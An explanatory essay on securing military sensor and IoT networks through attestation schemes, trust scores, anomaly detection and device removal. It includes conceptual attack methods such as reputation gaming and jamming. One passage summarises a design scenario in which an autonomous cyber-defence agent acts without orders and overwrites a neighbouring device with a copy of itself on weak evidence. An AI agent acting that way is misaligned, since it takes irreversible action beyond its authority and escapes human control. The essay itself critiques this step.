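Even keeping outsiders out depends on where a device stores its secrets. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test that connected a real microcontroller to simulated vehicles. To be admitted, the device sent its hardware address and a hash of its firmware, a short value that changes if the code changes, and the network looked the pair up in a table. But an outsider can copy a hardware address, and altered firmware can still send the expected hash. The researchers therefore say the check establishes admission, not identity.

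The usual remedy is secure hardware that keeps a key out of reach of ordinary software. According to *MADEA* (2025), such hardware is too costly for most Internet of Things devices, and cheaper hybrid designs need changes that off-the-shelf devices don't have. An army that borrows a city's cameras will therefore have to use them without secure hardware.

Manufacturers also sign firmware, and this has a similar limit. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows that code is authentic, not that it is harmless, because somebody may have corrupted it before the supplier signed it. An autonomous vehicle's main computer typically checks its own code, but its sensors may not check theirs. Signatures also typically don't cover calibration tables, which affect what a sensor reports.

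### How attestation works

In remote attestation, a trusted computer called the verifier first sends the device a random number *N*. Protected code on the device then combines *N* with the contents of the program memory, using a secret key *k*, and returns

*r* = MAC(*k*, software, *N*).

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that only a holder of the key *k* can produce. The verifier has the key and the approved software, so it can calculate the correct answer and compare it with the device's. Malware can't replay an old answer because *N* is new each time, and it can't calculate a new one because ordinary software can't read *k*.

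Checking program memory can be slow on small devices. A common microcontroller running at 8 megahertz takes about 450 milliseconds to process only 4 kilobytes, according to *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and colleagues, 2025). Malware may also infect a device just after one check and erase itself before the next. If a device is checked once an hour and the malware stays for ten minutes, an ordinary check has a one-in-six chance of finding it.

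One version of their system, TRAIN, deals with both problems by adding a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. The device attests this 32-byte record instead of the whole program, and the record still shows a change after the malware has gone. On a prototype, each check took 42.7 milliseconds at 115 milliwatts. These figures imply about 5 millijoules per check, although the paper's total is equivalent to 8 millijoules. Even at the higher figure, a check every minute would use about 12 joules a day, not counting the radio. An AA battery holds roughly 10,000 joules.

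### Checking a whole network

Checking devices one by one takes too long in a large network. In 2015, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues presented *SEDA*, which they believed was the first scheme for attesting a group of devices. The verifier contacts one device, which contacts its neighbours, which contact theirs, until the requests form a tree. Each device checks the devices directly below it, adds up how many were checked and how many passed, and sends the totals upwards. The first device signs the final count. The verifier receives one short message however large the network is, but the basic version doesn't identify which devices failed. *SANA* (2016) describes a scheme that identifies them, using signatures that devices can merge.

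*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme for devices that move and lose contact, whereas some other schemes need the network to stay connected during the check. Each device checks itself at set times against a stored list of approved software. It keeps a table marking every device in the network as healthy, compromised or unknown, and broadcasts the table to devices in range. Neighbours merge their tables, so the verifier can later get the status of the others from any healthy device.

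| Scheme | Evidence from hardware | Largest simulated network | Simulated result | Must stay connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Two prototype designs; with four neighbours, most devices need 0.9 s on the slower one and 0.01 s on the faster | 1,000,000 | In a tree, time grows with the logarithm of the network's size | Yes |
| SANA | Signing one report takes a small device 2.2 s | 1,000,000 | 2.5 s | Yes |
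| PADS | None; timings come from earlier prototypes | 8,196 moving devices | 95 per cent of devices know the status of 95 per cent in under 70 s | No |
| TRAIN | Three circuit boards; 0.04 s per check | 1,000,000 | 0.34 s if every device connects directly to the verifier | Yes |

The times can be compared only roughly because the processors differ. In SEDA, the device that starts the check must also sign the result. Signing takes almost a minute with the slower design, a figure the researchers partly estimated.

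The results for a million devices are a poor guide to how TRAIN would perform on a real radio network. Frolikov and colleagues simulated it at the application layer, and their figure of 0.34 seconds apparently doesn't account for devices competing for the channel. Each reply contains at least 64 bytes, so if a million devices shared one channel at the simulated rate of 250 kilobits a second, the replies alone would take at least 34 minutes. SEDA avoids this by adding up the results as they travel through the network.

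The PADS simulation used a more realistic radio model, but each device had only about two others in range on average. With 8,196 devices, each table is about 2 kilobytes, and each device broadcasts its table twice a second. If eight devices were in range of one another, these broadcasts would exceed the channel's capacity, so the design would have to change for a crowded street.

Asokan and colleagues also suggest checking a random sample. In a network of 100,000 devices, checking about 9 per cent is sufficient to estimate the share of compromised devices to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. This may be enough for a factory, but if an enemy had captured a single important sensor, there would be a 91 per cent chance that the sample left it out.

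### What attestation can't see

Frolikov and colleagues' attestation system guarantees that a device is running the right program, whatever data the program receives. They assume that an attacker can manipulate the sensors attached to the device, and they do not claim to detect this. A camera that photographs a disguised truck, or that someone has turned to face a wall, still passes attestation because its software is exactly what the army installed.

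Most of these schemes also exclude physical attacks, which are the obvious threat to a sensor left beside a road. One response is to watch for devices that go silent, since opening up a device takes time. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scheme in which devices regularly send each other a short "heartbeat" message, and neighbours report any device that misses its deadline.

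Heartbeats work much worse when links are poor. Suppose each device sends one a minute and its neighbours raise an alarm after five misses in a row. If 10 per cent of messages are lost at random, a working, uncompromised device causes a false alarm about once every 77 days. If jamming blocks half of them, it causes one about every hour, and a network of 1,000 such devices has about 16 false alarms a minute.

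Asokan and colleagues count a silent device as compromised because it isn't working properly, whether or not it has been attacked. Ambrosin and colleagues mark it as unknown because it may be out of range, saving its battery or affected by interference. The second rule suits a battlefield better, since under the first a jammer can make uncompromised devices look compromised. But the second rule also lets an attacker keep a compromised device from being marked as compromised by silencing it.

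### Scoring devices by their record

A trust score uses a device's reports instead of its software, so it can in principle expose a sensor that someone has turned to face a wall. In a common method called beta reputation, the score is

(1 + *a*) / (2 + *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the number of reports that other devices have confirmed and *b* is the number they have contradicted. A new device starts at 0.5. After 18 confirmed reports and two contradicted ones, its score is 19/22, or 0.86.

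An attacker can build up a good record before the decisive moment, as in the earlier example of 99 honest reports and one lie. With 98 confirmed reports and none contradicted, a captured sensor scores 0.99. One lie lowers the score only to 0.98, and the score would not fall below 0.5 until the sensor had told 99 lies.

A network can react faster by giving older reports less weight. Suppose it multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new report. A perfect record then scores about 0.92, and seven lies in a row bring it below 0.5. However, another 18 true reports raise it back above 0.85. An honest sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time averages only 0.83, so the patient liar still scores higher. If the enemy needs just one false label, neither version reacts in time.

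*DGTEN* (2025) calls this switching between true and false reports an on-off attack. Compromised devices can also give false ratings, either to lower a sound device's score ("bad-mouthing") or to raise one another's ("good-mouthing"). If they do this gradually, the scores never change suddenly enough to attract attention.

False ratings appear to do more damage than false reports. *IPEK* (2026) tests a trust system for road vehicles that share warnings, against attackers who misbehave only at chosen moments. The measure is again AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen honest vehicle has a better trust score than a randomly chosen attacker. When attackers falsified only their reports, the new system's AUROC was at least 0.989, even with 40 per cent of the vehicles attacking. Beta reputation did slightly worse against attackers who chose their moments, at 0.947 to 0.987.

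When the attackers also corrupted the ratings, the results were much worse. When attackers made up 30 per cent of the network and lied only about events of a certain severity, the new system scored 0.80 and beta reputation 0.68. With 35 or 40 per cent attackers, every method tested scored between 0.17 and 0.65, and in many runs the attackers had better scores than the honest vehicles, so the scores failed well before attackers made up half of the network. An army could reduce this risk by accepting ratings only from a few well-protected devices.

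### Watching how devices behave

Kott and colleagues wanted anomaly detection to cover unexpected patterns, unexplained changes and the absence of expected events. For example, if trucks pass three sensors on a road and the fourth reports nothing, the missing report is an anomaly. They also suggested probing the network to see how its devices respond.

They proposed fingerprinting devices by their power consumption but reported no test. A processor draws different amounts of current for different work, so extra code may alter the pattern. Heat, an ageing battery or a busy night would also change it. The measurement would have to come from a circuit that malware can't control, because an infected device could otherwise report its normal consumption. The method seems better suited to finding a program that runs all the time than one that changes a single label from "foe" to "friend", which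 takes very little computing.

Other researchers look for the malware itself. In a 2018 abstract reproduced by CPS-VO, an online research library, Azmoodeh, Dehghantanha and Choo describe a neural network that classifies programs by their sequence of processor instructions. They report that it still works when an attacker adds junk instructions to disguise the malware. Like attestation, this method examines a device's program rather than what its sensors observe.

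The random noise in a sensor's measurements can also serve as a fingerprint. *NoiSense* (2017), which deals with industrial plants, proposes disturbing a sensor slightly at a random time. If the readings are real, their noise should change. An attacker sending made-up readings needs about a minute to recognise and imitate the change, and the mismatch during that time reveals the attack. This could expose a captured device that has been replaying old data for hours, but it is probably too slow to catch a false label for a truck that passes in ten seconds.

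Physical challenges can also test for some false scenes. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) notes that sensors are largely vulnerable to attacks on the signal before they convert it to digital data. An active sensor, such as a radar, sends out a signal and measures its echo. If the sensor skips a pulse at random and an echo still arrives, someone is transmitting a false one. The test would not expose Russia's decoy drones, because their lenses only reflect the pulses they receive.

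### Policies for a network under attack

In *CAPD* (2022), Chukkapalli, Joshi and colleagues worked with the US Army Research Laboratory on how a battlefield network should respond when something goes wrong. Their framework stores facts about devices, their observations and known attacks in a linked database, and uses rules to choose a response. They built a small testbed with Jetson Nano computers to represent a scouting platoon and described four situations.

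In the first case, an attack reduces the bandwidth between a camera and a lieutenant's handheld device. The system switches from colour video to greyscale video, then to still pictures and finally to a tank count from the camera's own software. In the second, jamming blocks a 4G link and the system changes to a slower long-range radio. In the third, someone covers the camera or fills the air with smoke, and the system uses a microphone instead. In the fourth, the enemy attacks the devices at one location and nearby drones turn their cameras towards it.

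Chukkapalli and colleagues show that such rules can be written and run, but they give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or response times. The situations they cover mostly involve missing data, and they leave poisoned sensor data, which would look normal, to future work.

In the first situation, an enemy can also jam the link to make the system replace a picture with the words "three tanks", which nobody at the other end can check. It might be safer to send the count with a small image of one vehicle, or at least to mark the count as unconfirmed.

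A planned addition would let the database withdraw conclusions that depended on data from a device later found to be unreliable. For this to work, the network would have to record which reports each conclusion came from.

According to another abstract on CPS-VO, Karim and Rawat (2021) generated artificial data on platoon manoeuvres and the detection of roadside bombs. They trained five kinds of classifier to recommend what to transmit, and by which path, as threats changed. Decision jungles, a compact relative of decision trees, were the most accurate and needed the least computing to train, though the abstract gives no accuracy figures. The classifiers were meant to protect the data from eavesdroppers, so the result doesn't show whether they could recognise a false report.

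### Discarding suspect devices

Kott and colleagues thought that a force with plenty of devices could use "disposable" security, in which it discards or disconnects any device it suspects is compromised. On paper, this works well if nobody fakes the alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 devices are compromised, and a test flags 90 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the sound ones. Discarding every flagged device removes 45 compromised devices and about 48 sound ones. The compromised share falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and the network keeps more than 900 devices.

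But the enemy can use the same rule to remove sound devices. In the earlier example, where nine sensors, three of them compromised, vote on an enemy vehicle, the majority is right with probability 0.886. If the enemy gets two sound sensors discarded, the remaining four must all be right to outvote the three compromised ones, and the probability falls to 0.66. If a third is discarded, the compromised sensors can always prevent a correct majority. The enemy can do this without capturing another device, by making three sound ones look suspicious, for example by jamming their heartbeats or giving them bad ratings.

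*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, a paper by Army researchers, describes a design scenario in which a software agent protecting one device finds malware and asks headquarters for instructions. Jamming prevents a reply, so the agent asks two neighbouring agents and then acts alone. One neighbour's answer finally arrives with an invalid signature. The agent concludes that the neighbour is compromised and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

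An invalid signature shows only that the neighbour's key didn't sign the message as received. The neighbour may be compromised, but interference may also have damaged the message, or an outsider may have sent it in the neighbour's name. In the last two cases, the agent would have wiped a sound device when it only needed to reject the message. The researchers warn that false alarms could block essential communications. They also suggest requiring several devices to agree before an agent copies itself to a new one, but the agent in the scenario can't reach those devices.

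PADS is vulnerable if an enemy can physically break into a device, a case its designers excluded. In the version they tested, all devices share one key, so an enemy who extracted it from one device could write false tables for the rest. When two tables disagree, the merging rule keeps the worse verdict, so a false "compromised" verdict would spread through the network. Giving each device its own signing key would limit the damage, but on a small device, creating a signature can take a thousand times longer than creating a shared-key code.

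An army could also require several devices to report another as compromised before removing it. If three sensors in a group of nine were compromised, the army would need to require at least four reports so that those three couldn't get a sound device removed. But a device that only three others can observe could then never be removed this way, even if it sent false data. The army could instead quarantine a suspected device, so that the network keeps receiving its reports but doesn't use them until someone has checked it. If the suspicion proves false, the army loses the use of those reports for a few hours but keeps the sensor. Limiting how many devices the network can quarantine at once without a person's approval would stop an enemy from getting them all quarantined in one attack.

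Discarding devices works best when the enemy can't easily cause alarms and replacements are nearby. It makes less sense for the only radar covering a valley.

### When links fail

Kott and colleagues expected that civilian wireless links would typically cover only a few metres before the data reached a cable, while military ones would need to cover at least a few kilometres. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) lists distance, reflections at low altitude, sharp manoeuvres, interference and hardware failures among the reasons drone links drop out. Swarms on reconnaissance spread out to cover more ground, which makes these failures more likely. According to *From Ground to Sky* (2025), a network of aircraft can temporarily split into several parts with no link between them.

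A device that has lost contact with headquarters can still check a neighbour's signature if it has stored the necessary keys. It can also check its own software. In *SeED* (2017), Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni had devices start their own attestation, partly because an attacker can flood a device with fake requests if it answers requests from outside. *ERASMUS* (2017) also relies on self-measurement and recommends it for groups of devices that move a lot. It adds that checks on demand may keep a large part of a network busy at once. This matters little if a check takes 43 milliseconds, but much more if it takes several seconds while a vehicle is passing.

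Trust scores are less reliable when a few sensors lose contact with the rest of the network. A group of three can still compare reports, but two compromised sensors would form a majority. Older scores from the full network would help, provided that each device carries a copy and the enemy hadn't already built up a good record for the compromised sensors.

Removal is the hardest step to carry out across a broken network. If one part expels a captured drone, the drone can fly to another part that hasn't received notice of the expulsion and present a valid key. Keys that expire would limit this. A stolen key that lasted six hours would be useless by the next day, but the same limit would lock out any uncompromised unit that jamming had cut off for longer than that. The right lifetime depends on how long units usually lose contact, which an army could measure in exercises such as its NGC2 network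 trials.

Kott and colleagues wanted the network to keep a minimal "get me home" capability if most of it collapsed or became untrustworthy. For identification, an isolated unit in that case might fall back on its own sensors and coded replies, and treat labels it can't trace to a source as unconfirmed.
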